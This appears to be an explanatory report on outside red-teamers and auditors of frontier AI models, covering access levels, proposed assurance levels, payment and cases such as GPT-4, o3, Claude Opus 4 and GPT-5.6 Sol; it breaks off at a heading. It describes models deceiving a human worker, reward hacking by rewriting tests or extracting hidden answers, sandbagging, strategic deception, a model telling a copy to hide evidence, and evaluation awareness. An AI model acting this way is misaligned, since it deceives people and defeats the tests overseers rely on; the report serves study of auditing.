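# External red-teamers and third-party auditors at frontier AI developers: what they do, who pays them and whether they change practice

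## What outside assessors do at an AI developer

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their own models before release, for example to see whether a model can carry out cyberattacks or give advice on biological weapons, and summarise the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. The same company then decides whether the results permit a release. Outside assessors are people and organisations, other than the developer's employees, who test the models or examine the safety work behind them. OpenAI has worked with them since it launched GPT-4 in 2023.

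*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for wanting outside assessors. A developer cannot foresee every danger of its own system, and outsiders bring knowledge and suspicion that its staff may lack. Pressure to launch quickly can also lead its safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early.

### One claim and five ways to check it

If a developer claims that its new model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, it may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that safeguards such as refusals, filters and monitoring keep novices from getting at knowledge the model has. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats capability and safeguards as separate claims that need separate test set-ups. Much of the difference between kinds of assessor is in which of the two they examine.

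Red-teamers attack a model's safeguards by rewording a forbidden request, splitting it into harmless-looking pieces, or searching for a jailbreak, a pattern of prompts that gets past the model's refusals. If a red-teamer obtains dangerous instructions, the safeguards have failed, though she may not know whether the instructions would work in a laboratory. A more skilled attacker might still succeed where she fails. Developers partly compensate by using many red-teamers. According to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 external red-teamers speaking 45 languages worked on successive versions of GPT-4o over several months.

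Third-party evaluation measures the capability itself, using the assessor's own methods. An evaluator might give the model the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark from the nonprofit SecureBio. The evaluator needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, because otherwise a low score may only show that the model declined to answer. Even a valid score is only indirect evidence of whether the model could help someone grow a virus, because answering questions about viruses is different from growing one.

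In expert probing, specialists try the model on realistic work from their own field and judge how useful it is. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such an exercise for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users. Biology experts devised end-to-end scenarios, ran them on a "helpful-only" model (one trained to answer any request, including harmful ones) and scored how much it would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. This assesses the model's usefulness more directly than a benchmark does, but the novice score is an expert's guess about what a novice could do with the answers.

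A methodology reviewer examines the developer's study rather than testing the model, checking, for example, whom the developer counted as a novice and how hard it tried to draw out the model's best performance. OpenAI chose this kind of review for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. The question was whether an attacker could make the model dangerous in biology or cybersecurity by training it further. Few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment to run that experiment, so the assessors spent several weeks reviewing OpenAI's methods and test records instead. OpenAI changed parts of its procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the rest. The weakness of this approach is that reviewers can only criticise the evidence the developer gives them.

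Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as using non-public information to verify a developer's claims and to assess its systems and practices against a standard. An auditor checking the pathogen claim would ask whether the tests took place as described, whether the tested model is the one customers now use, and whether the people who approved the release followed the company's written policy. The standard can be that policy, a law or common industry practice. An audit against a lax standard is easy to pass, and Brundage and colleagues concede that verifying a company's claims is worth little if the claims are trivial.

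### What the assessor can see

All of this depends on the assessor's access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box access, in which the auditor sends queries and reads the outputs, from white-box access to the model's inner workings. Gray-box access gives a partial view of those workings. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built and deployed the model. The table applies Brundage and colleagues' definitions to the pathogen claim.

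| Access | What the assessor gets | What it could add on the pathogen claim |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to queries | Whether the product gives out dangerous instructions |
| Gray-box | Also the chain of thought (the text a model writes as it reasons before answering), output probabilities or some internal activity | Whether the reasoning contains knowledge that the answer leaves out |
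| White-box | Also the weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour), all internal activity and the architecture | Whether changes to the internals bring out knowledge that queries missed |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, internal documents and logs, helpful-only versions, custom further training | Whether the developer removed virology papers from the training data, and what its own tests found |

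The terms for assessors' access are not quite settled. Casper and colleagues classify further training of the model as white-box access, while Brundage and colleagues classify it as "outside the box", so a report that mentions only "white-box access" doesn't make clear whether assessors could train the model. A full list of the forms of access should also include interviews with staff, because employees can describe how written policies work in practice.

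*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under examination and lets an auditor query that system repeatedly with little trouble. The worst answer an assessor finds shows that the model is at least that dangerous, but black-box access can't establish an upper limit, because a prompt she never tried might produce a worse answer.

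Reading a model's chain of thought can change how an assessor interprets a result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 questions in a setting where a high score might lead OpenAI to block the model's release or train the capability away. A model that protected itself would answer badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. GPT-5.5 answered correctly, which would have reassured an assessor who saw only the answers. But Apollo could also read the reasoning, and OpenAI reports that in 52% of these samples Apollo found clear signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), compared with none of the comparison samples. The good behaviour may be genuine, but this test can't establish that.

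Time and computing power also limit what an assessor can find. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the amount of text models could process in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of words), performance rose by up to 59% and was still climbing. A test with too little time or computing power would have missed that. Yet short deadlines are normal. In September 2026, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that SecureBio had agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, cut down its plans to fit, and then got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for such work, puts the time an independent evaluation often needs at 20 business days or more.

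Deep access remains rare. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and hardly any saw training data or model internals. Chains of thought are a partial exception, since Apollo and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, have been able to read them in their work on OpenAI's models since GPT-5.

### An experiment with a planted objective

The best-known evidence on how much a lack of access hinders auditors comes from a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to pursue the goal of exploiting flaws in the way training rewards a model, a behaviour called reward hacking, and then to conceal that goal under questioning. Four teams who did not know the goal tried to discover it.

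*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four auditing teams found the model's objective. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, say that auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data, and that the team limited to queries failed. They point out that most third-party auditors are also limited to queries.

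The result is suggestive, but it rests on one team's failure, and a different team with the same access might have done better. The result alone also doesn't show whether the other three teams succeeded because of the weights or the training data.

AuditBench used a larger sample and had more mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent, rather than a human team, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could name ten suspected behaviours at the end. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised that to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied text openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain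 text, outside the usual question-and-answer format. Tools that looked inside the model did worse. One of them, which pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3% because the model invented misdeeds and the agent pursued them.

This does not overturn the 2025 finding. None of the tools gave the agent any training data, which the successful human teams had. The winning tool also needs more access than a member of the public gets from a chatbot, even though it counts as "black-box" here. And the agent often had good evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it. The hardest group of models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then had the stronger of two kinds of training in concealment. On these models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a second auditing game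 from 2025, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging. Together, the experiments support asking for more than queries, but they give no reason to assume that an assessor with the weights will find what a developer has missed.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know whether it describes a three-week test or a three-year inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rise as the auditor takes less on trust.

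| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through queries, chains of thought, the system with safety filters off, some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Also partial internals, logs, full safety arguments, some training data, staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs |
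| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, weights and training data, with continuous monitoring and the right to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, the hardware itself, and sites at short notice | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of |

An AAL-1 auditor examining the pathogen claim might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model gives novices useful help. An AAL-2 auditor could add that she had re-run a sample of the developer's own tests and confirmed that customers get the same model that was tested. Both conclusions assume that the developer may be careless but is not lying. Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits address deliberate deception.

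The January 2026 paper proposing the AAL scale describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples, and most outside testing falls short of that level. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It predicted that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year, given some investment, but considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible for now. It estimates, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000, an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. The scale is still a proposal, and its many authors include staff of METR, Apollo and other organisations that would be candidates to do the auditing.

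### The main assessors

NPR quotes one estimate that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Eight of them matter most for the cases that follow.

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, and reviews developers' risk arguments.
- Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, deceive or sandbag.
- Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems.
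- SecureBio, also a nonprofit, evaluates what models can do in biology.
- Irregular evaluates cyberattack capabilities, including those of GPT-5.
- Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind AEF-1.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models and their safeguards, often before release.
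- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the Commerce Department. In 2025, as OpenAI recounts, its experts looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent.

### Independence and effect

This section uses two measures to assess every case below. One is independence, which depends on who chooses the assessor, who pays, and who controls publication. At present the developer usually chooses the assessor and can choose a different one next time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

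OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, in cash or free use of its models, and never makes it depend on the result. Some assessors decline. Brundage and colleagues doubt that this condition is enough, because an assessor may still expect future work or access to depend on a friendly report. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. OpenAI's contracts also require assessors to get its written approval before publishing. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer with access like an employee's, may see a great deal but lack full independence, because she owes her place there to the company.

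Assessments can also be judged by their effects. An assessment can show something new, for instance that a model can guide a novice through a difficult laboratory step, and it can lead to public disclosure of that finding. The developer can make a fix, such as a better filter, or change a release or training decision by postponing a launch or stopping a training run. An assessment can also change a standing practice, so that every later model goes through the same test. Some assessments have only one of these effects. For example, a finding that stays in a confidential report informs only the developer.

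For the last three, it is also necessary to ask whether the developer would have done the same without the assessor. A company that repairs a flaw after an outside report may already have known about it from its own tests. The evidence for the assessor's influence is stronger where a dated record puts the finding before the change, or where the developer lists the advice it took and the advice it refused, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. A developer's public thanks are weaker evidence, since giving them improves its reputation for openness. An assessor's influence can also be underestimated. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect an outside review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier, in which case the assessor finds fewer problems and the review appears to have changed nothing.

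## Tests before release: GPT-4, o3 and an early Claude Opus 4

Most outside testing takes place in the last few weeks before a developer releases a model. The developer gives the assessor remote access to one or more checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points in its training. It later summarises the findings in the system card. The tests of GPT-4, o3 and Claude Opus 4 all followed this pattern. Which checkpoint the assessors had and how long they had it strongly affected what they could conclude.

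### GPT-4: a pilot on an unfinished model

Before launching GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as part of a wider programme of red-teaming by outside experts. ARC's testing team, ARC Evals, became the separate nonprofit METR in December 2023. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had been a researcher at OpenAI for three years. TIME reports that she left in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop such tests.

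ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could operate without human help. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, call this ability "autonomous replication and adaptation", which means acquiring resources, making copies of oneself and coping with new obstacles. A model with this ability could earn money, rent computers and copy itself onto them, and its developer could not simply switch it off.

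A language model on its own produces only text, so testers connect it to a program, called a scaffold, that lets it act. The scaffold gives the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a list of actions it may take. The model chooses an action, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. This cycle repeats while a person watches and can step in.

In the best-known episode of the GPT-4 tests, the model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, and the worker asked whether it was a robot. When the testers had the model reason out loud, it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. ARC was mainly testing whether the model could replicate on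 its own, though, and found the versions it tested ineffective at this.

OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that that answer did not cover the version of GPT-4 it released. ARC never had that version, which could take in more text at once and solved problems better. Weaknesses in those two areas had held the earlier versions back. ARC also could not fine-tune the model (train it further) on the tasks in the test. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement required ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

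The lack of fine-tuning undermined the logic of the test. As TIME describes METR's method, testers give a model every advantage they can think of, including the best prompts, useful tools and extra training. If the model still falls far short, they can be fairly confident that it would also fail outside the test, and that a slightly stronger model would too. ARC did not have that margin of safety with GPT-4. It could report that the model had failed with the help available, but not how much more help the model would have needed to succeed.

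Some people nevertheless described the exercise as an audit. METR later rejected that label for both GPT-4 and its similar work on Anthropic's Claude, calling them "informal pilots of what an audit might involve". A confidentiality agreement covered everything, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It also lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs, and nobody had formally agreed that the results would inform the release decision.

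The exercise therefore produced a new finding, which OpenAI disclosed along with its limits, but a worse result would not have obliged OpenAI to do anything. The pilot did not immediately become routine. METR lists no evaluation between those of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and that of GPT-4o in August 2024. Providing access takes work from the developer, and Anthropic said that its collaboration with METR had required significant scientific and engineering support. The tests were also immature, and Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME during that gap that "the evals are not ready."

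### o3: at most three weeks, and a model that cheated

By April 2025, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, several organisations were sharing the testing. OpenAI described their roles in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. METR measured how well o3 could work autonomously and how often it gamed its tasks. Apollo looked for scheming and deception, and the company Pattern Labs tested the model's skill at cyberattacks. The US government's institute tested cyber and biological capabilities. Its British counterpart tested those as well as chemical capabilities and autonomy, and received an early version of the safeguards.

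These assessors had better access than ARC had two years earlier. OpenAI gave them early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, and gave some of them a helpful-only version. It did not report letting anyone fine-tune the model, so one of the two gaps in the GPT-4 test remained.

Time was the tighter constraint. OpenAI reported that the longest continuous access any outside assessor had to o3 lasted more than two weeks and at most three. Even three weeks, or 15 business days, is less than AEF-1's figure of 20 business days.

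METR's experience with o3 shows why testers need time. In its tasks, a model writes software or does AI research, and a program usually scores the result. METR had tried the tasks on people and AI agents beforehand to make sure the instructions were clear and cheating was difficult. Recent models still cheated by rewriting the tests or the scoring code, or by finding the existing answer that the scoring program used to check their work.

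This is reward hacking, and an assessor who misses it will publish a score that is too high. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR searched for cases on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems that each take a human engineer several hours. METR read the runs with suspiciously high scores by hand. This works because successful cheating tends to produce extreme scores, but it would miss cheating that led to an ordinary score. METR collected many examples from o3. It thought o3's behaviour might differ between RE-Bench and its other tasks because the RE-Bench problems are harder or the scaffolds were different. It had also seen similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in o1, an earlier OpenAI model, and regarded the problem as general to recent models.

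METR dates its evaluation of o3 to April 16, 2025, the day of the launch, and its longer account of the cheating to June 5. Reading transcripts is slow, and some of the most useful analysis appeared after the public had been using the model for weeks. Apollo's findings also came out on launch day. Apollo reported that o3 and the smaller o4-mini scored lower than o1 on tests of scheming, but still sandbagged and sabotaged tasks when that helped them towards a goal. People could use this information to decide how far to trust o3, but it came too late for public debate over whether OpenAI should release it.

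The time that developers allow has not grown since. The longest outside access to GPT-5 was again between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), and the institute's 2026 edition gives the same figure for GPT-5.5. Google DeepMind allowed between three and five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between two and three for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The UK AI Security Institute received a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 22, 2025, seven days before Anthropic released the model. Over the same period, models became able to carry out much longer tasks, which take longer to run and check, so testers can now do less testing in the same number of weeks.

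### Claude Opus 4: advice against deployment

In the spring of 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo to look for blind spots in its assessment of Claude Opus 4. Apollo tested an early snapshot of the model for sabotage, sandbagging, strategic deception and "in-context scheming", in which a model covertly pursues a goal it picked up from the material it is given.

*A Science of Scheming*, Apollo Research's summary of its work, says that the early Claude Opus 4 snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model the organisation had studied. *A safety institute advised against releasing an early version of Anthropic’s Claude*, a news story from launch day, adds that the snapshot was much more proactive in its "subversion attempts" than earlier models and sometimes doubled down on a deception when testers asked follow-up questions.

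Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the early version of Claude Opus 4, either to customers or inside the company. As Fortune (2025) reported, the public learned of this advice because Anthropic included it in the system card released with the finished model on May 22.

Apollo was worried about how often the snapshot deceived people when deception was useful. It judged the model not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, even in the runs where it schemed. The inclusion of internal use is also unusual. A developer's own employees work with new models before customers do, and a model that deceives them can do damage inside the company too.

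Anthropic replied in the system card that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had already seen in the same early version. It attributed most of the deception to a known defect that it had not yet fixed when Apollo received the snapshot. The model obeyed harmful instructions in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Most of Apollo's tests use system prompts, and a model that is far too obedient may lie to achieve a goal if the prompt tells it to put that goal first.

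This explanation is plausible, and other parts of the card support it. Simon Willison, a software developer, quoted a passage on his blog in which Anthropic describes the same excessive deference in other settings. In another passage he quoted, Anthropic reports that an early checkpoint sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from the company's own published research, probably because transcripts of that research had ended up in the checkpoint's training data.

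The explanation makes the snapshot's behaviour easier to repair, but not harmless. Customers can write system prompts too, and a model that deceives people whenever its instructions make deception useful is dangerous if a customer wants it to deceive. The excessive obedience could also have hidden a subtler defect. If it accounted for most of the deception, the rest was more interesting, and testing a version without the excessive obedience would have been the way to isolate it.

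Apollo did not run that test. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version without hiring Apollo to repeat the assessment. The evidence that this had fixed the behaviours Apollo measured therefore came from Anthropic. A second assessment would have taken perhaps a few weeks, and it would have provided evidence about the model that people were going to use, rather than only a warning about a discarded version.

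It is hard to credit Apollo with the repair itself. Anthropic says it already knew about the problem, and no dated record shows that Apollo's report came first. A company would probably have fixed a known defect of that size before launch anyway.

Apollo's warning added three things to Anthropic's own findings. First, Apollo had designed its tests separately, so its confirmation makes it less likely that Anthropic had misread its own results. Second, Apollo had already tested several OpenAI models and could say that this snapshot was worse than its competitors, which Anthropic's staff could not easily have established on their own. Third, Apollo plainly recommended against deploying the snapshot. Developers' system cards describe many worrying behaviours in neutral language, and a reader may struggle to tell which are serious. Apollo's recommendation was easy to understand, and newspapers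 reported it.

Apollo showed some independence by giving blunt advice to Anthropic while depending on it for access. Anthropic published the advice and gave Apollo a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 four months later. But the advice concerned a version that Anthropic had no plans to sell, so publishing it caused the company some embarrassment but no loss of revenue. This case doesn't show whether a developer would act on the same advice about a finished model a week before launch.

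### GPT-5.6 Sol: a test without a usable score

METR had much better access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 than ARC had in its 2023 pilot. METR (2026) tested the final checkpoint and a version without safeguards, read the model's unedited chain of thought and received OpenAI's answers to a risk questionnaire, but it still could not produce a number it trusted.

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the estimated length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is based on how long skilled people need. The measure still worked fairly well in November 2025, when METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and concluded that the model was a low-risk step beyond its predecessor.

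GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR chose to count the cheating attempts.

| How METR counts the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
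|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

Each method has a drawback. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for exploiting a flaw in the test. Excluding cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model, which is why the interval in that row is so wide. METR says none of the three figures is a robust measurement.

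METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. The conclusion may well be right, but it has weaker support than an independent measurement would provide, because it relies partly on the company's own data. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

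The evaluation was more informative about OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring in one respect, because the misconduct was fairly open and OpenAI had caught and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would probably notice something worse. METR also credited OpenAI with not training the model against its chain of thought, since such training might teach a model to hide its intentions.

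If the next model misbehaves much less, it may have improved, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR, which has run tests before release since GPT-4, says such a drop would make it more concerned. It also says a traditional test before release cannot distinguish between these explanations, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A clean result could therefore become harder to interpret as models improve.

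METR has continued to do these tests and lists one of Claude Opus 5.5, carried out with Anthropic and dated September 22, 2026. But it does not test every important model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because it was short of capacity and was prioritizing a longer assessment of OpenAI.

### When the model recognises the test

Cheating distorts measurements of what a model can do. Tests of how a model tends to behave have a different weakness, which is that the model may recognize it is being tested. Apollo found this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in GPT-5.5's reasoning.

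Apollo's summaries show the problem growing. In August 2025 Apollo found that GPT-5 regularly reasoned about the purpose of its evaluations. A month later it found strong evaluation awareness in a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also sandbagged in some tests. In May 2026 it reported that Muse Spark, a model from Meta, had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed.

A study that Apollo and OpenAI published in September 2025 shows how this limits what an assessor can conclude. They applied a training method meant to stop models from scheming, then ran tests designed to provoke covert misbehaviour. The trained models misbehaved significantly less, though they still did so sometimes. They had also become better at recognising when their alignment was being tested, which Apollo says complicates the results. Suppose a model misbehaves in ten tests out of a hundred before the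 training and in one afterwards. An assessor can't tell from that drop alone whether the model has become more honest or just better at noticing tests and behaving well in them. In the second case, it could still misbehave in ordinary use.

One partial remedy is for assessors to read the chain of thought and count how often the model mentions a test, but that count is a minimum, because a model could recognise a test without writing it down. Another is to change details of the test environment and see whether the behaviour changes, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a model behaves well only when the scenario looks artificial, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. Good behaviour in every variant is harder to interpret, because the model may be trustworthy or every variant may have looked artificial to it.

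Apollo's own research gives a reason to take the pessimistic reading seriously. In a July 2026 paper, Apollo asks whether visible misbehaviour is declining in frontier models because they are becoming aligned or because they are getting better at doing what they think their grader rewards. It found that the reinforcement learning developers use on their commercial models, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, makes them seek reward more. Such a model would behave well in a safety test because it expects the grader to reward that, and it might stop behaving well when there is no grader.

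The wording of Apollo's conclusions has changed over the same period. In its summaries for GPT-4o in 2024 and for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, Apollo said that each model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic harm through scheming. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it said only that it had found no evidence of substantially higher risk than in the models it used for comparison, mostly recent OpenAI models. This newer claim is easier to defend but weaker, because if each model is slightly riskier than the last, every one of them can pass such a comparison while the total risk rises. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment.

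### How many developers commission such tests

The most recent systematic comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine leading companies and uses evidence up to June 3, 2026. It found that four of them had documented some pre-release testing of their flagship models by outside testers.

| Developer and model | Outside testing before release | Most extensive access reported |
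|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, and the US and UK government institutes | Helpful-only version, with chain of thought where needed |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Safety filters off |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo, Irregular, Scale AI and Handshake AI, with SecureBio and others on biological risk | Helpful-only version |
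| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Unreleased checkpoints, with chain of thought |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Not specified in the system card | None reported |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None, according to the company | None |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No public mention | None reported |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | No public mention | None reported |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | No public mention | None reported |

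The four are all American or, in Google DeepMind's case, American-owned, and they received the four highest overall grades in the index. The table measures disclosure as much as practice, because the institute relies on what companies publish and on survey answers it can't verify. A company that says nothing may still have commissioned such a test, and only Z.ai says it didn't.

A long list of names also doesn't prove that the testing was thorough. Anthropic names only one assessor for Claude Opus 4.7, but that assessor examined both cyberattack skills and misaligned behaviour and could read the model's reasoning. Some of the firms on Meta's list helped it design experiments and interpret results, which is useful but not the same as independent testing.

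Companies also start and stop reporting outside tests. In the institute's late 2025 comparison, which covered eight of the nine companies, Meta's entry for Llama 4 mentions no outside testing, but by the following summer Meta had one of the longest lists of testers. Google DeepMind had used outside groups for Gemini 2.5 Pro but had not named them individually. Two other companies reported less than before. xAI had told the institute that unnamed outsiders tested Grok 4 and had access for more than five weeks, the longest that any company reported. It specified nothing for Grok 4.1 and did not answer the survey. Z.ai had reported that a Chinese government-affiliated academy evaluated its earlier model GLM-4.6, but it reported no outside evaluation of GLM-5. Counting xAI's unnamed testers, five of eight companies claimed some outside testing in late 2025, compared with four of nine in mid-2026.

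Tests done before public release may still come after employees have begun to use the model widely. OpenAI told the institute that outside assessors finished testing GPT-5.5 only after it was in broad use inside the company, as had happened with GPT-5. Meta said that the tests of Muse Spark came before broad internal use. Apollo's advice on the early Claude Opus 4 covered internal use as well as public release. Under OpenAI's schedule, such a warning could arrive after staff had already been working with the model for some time.

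The gap between the tested and released models, which limited ARC's work on GPT-4, has narrowed but not closed. OpenAI gave assessors its final launch candidates for o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its own last round of safety evaluations, and that its published summary for the model did not mention them.

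## OpenAI's contract terms for outside assessors

An assessor who tests a model before its release works under a contract with the developer that determines how much of her findings can be shared with others. These contracts are usually secret, but in November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its own, along with an explanation of how it pays assessors and reviews their reports. Together with METR's notes on its own evaluations, this material lets readers follow an engagement from the invitation to the published report.

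### Who gets invited

OpenAI decides whom to invite. It has described no open competition for organisations such as Apollo or SecureBio, and says only that it works with groups that have deep expertise in particular risks. It has recruited individuals more openly. OpenAI (2023) invited experts to apply for its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of people it could ask to test any model, and named 26 fields of interest, from chemistry to child safety. It looked for people who had proven expertise, spoke more than one language, came from backgrounds and regions that the industry tends to overlook, and had "no conflicts of interest", which it did not define. Technical skill was optional. OpenAI picked members for each project, so membership did not guarantee work, and a member might contribute as little as five hours a year.

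Organisations face stricter conditions. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says its member firms look for assessors with expertise in the risk in question, rigorous and well-documented methods, independent judgement and "security readiness". Security readiness covers strict handling of data, confidentiality agreements and controls on who can use the model, and the assessor has to demonstrate all this before getting privileged access. These conditions are reasonable for someone handling a model that will answer any question about pathogens, but they favour established organisations, since a new one must pay for secure systems before it has any access to show funders.

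The Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need. In practice, the developer decides what that minimum is before the assessor has seen enough to disagree. The Forum also treats designing tests for a developer's internal use as third-party assessment when outside specialists do it. These specialists may be very good, but they are more like temporary staff than independent assessors.

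### What assessors are paid

OpenAI pays its assessors in money or credits, regardless of what they find. It has published no rates for organisations, and there seems to be no public figure for what a group such as Apollo or Irregular receives for testing one model. For o3, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute only that it had paid private consultants "in some instances". Leonard Tang, who runs the testing company Haize Labs, told Sherwood News that OpenAI had paid his firm for red-teaming GPT-4o. In the same interview, he said the industry needed testers with no conflict of interest.

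The best pay figures for individual testers come from a Financial Times article, *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), which draws on interviews with more than a dozen of the roughly 50 experts OpenAI hired to test GPT-4. Most had received about $100 an hour, and each had worked between 10 and 40 hours over several months, so a tester on that rate earned between $1,000 and $4,000. That is too little to make a professor dependent on OpenAI, though even 40 hours does not allow a deep investigation. The only large sum OpenAI has advertised is the $25,000 top prize in its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which, unlike hourly pay, depends on the result.

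METR declines payment, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says it uses the companies' free access and tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. OpenAI counts such credits as a form of compensation. METR has a practical reason to accept them, because its evaluations can use many tokens. It allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per task attempt.

### From first access to approval

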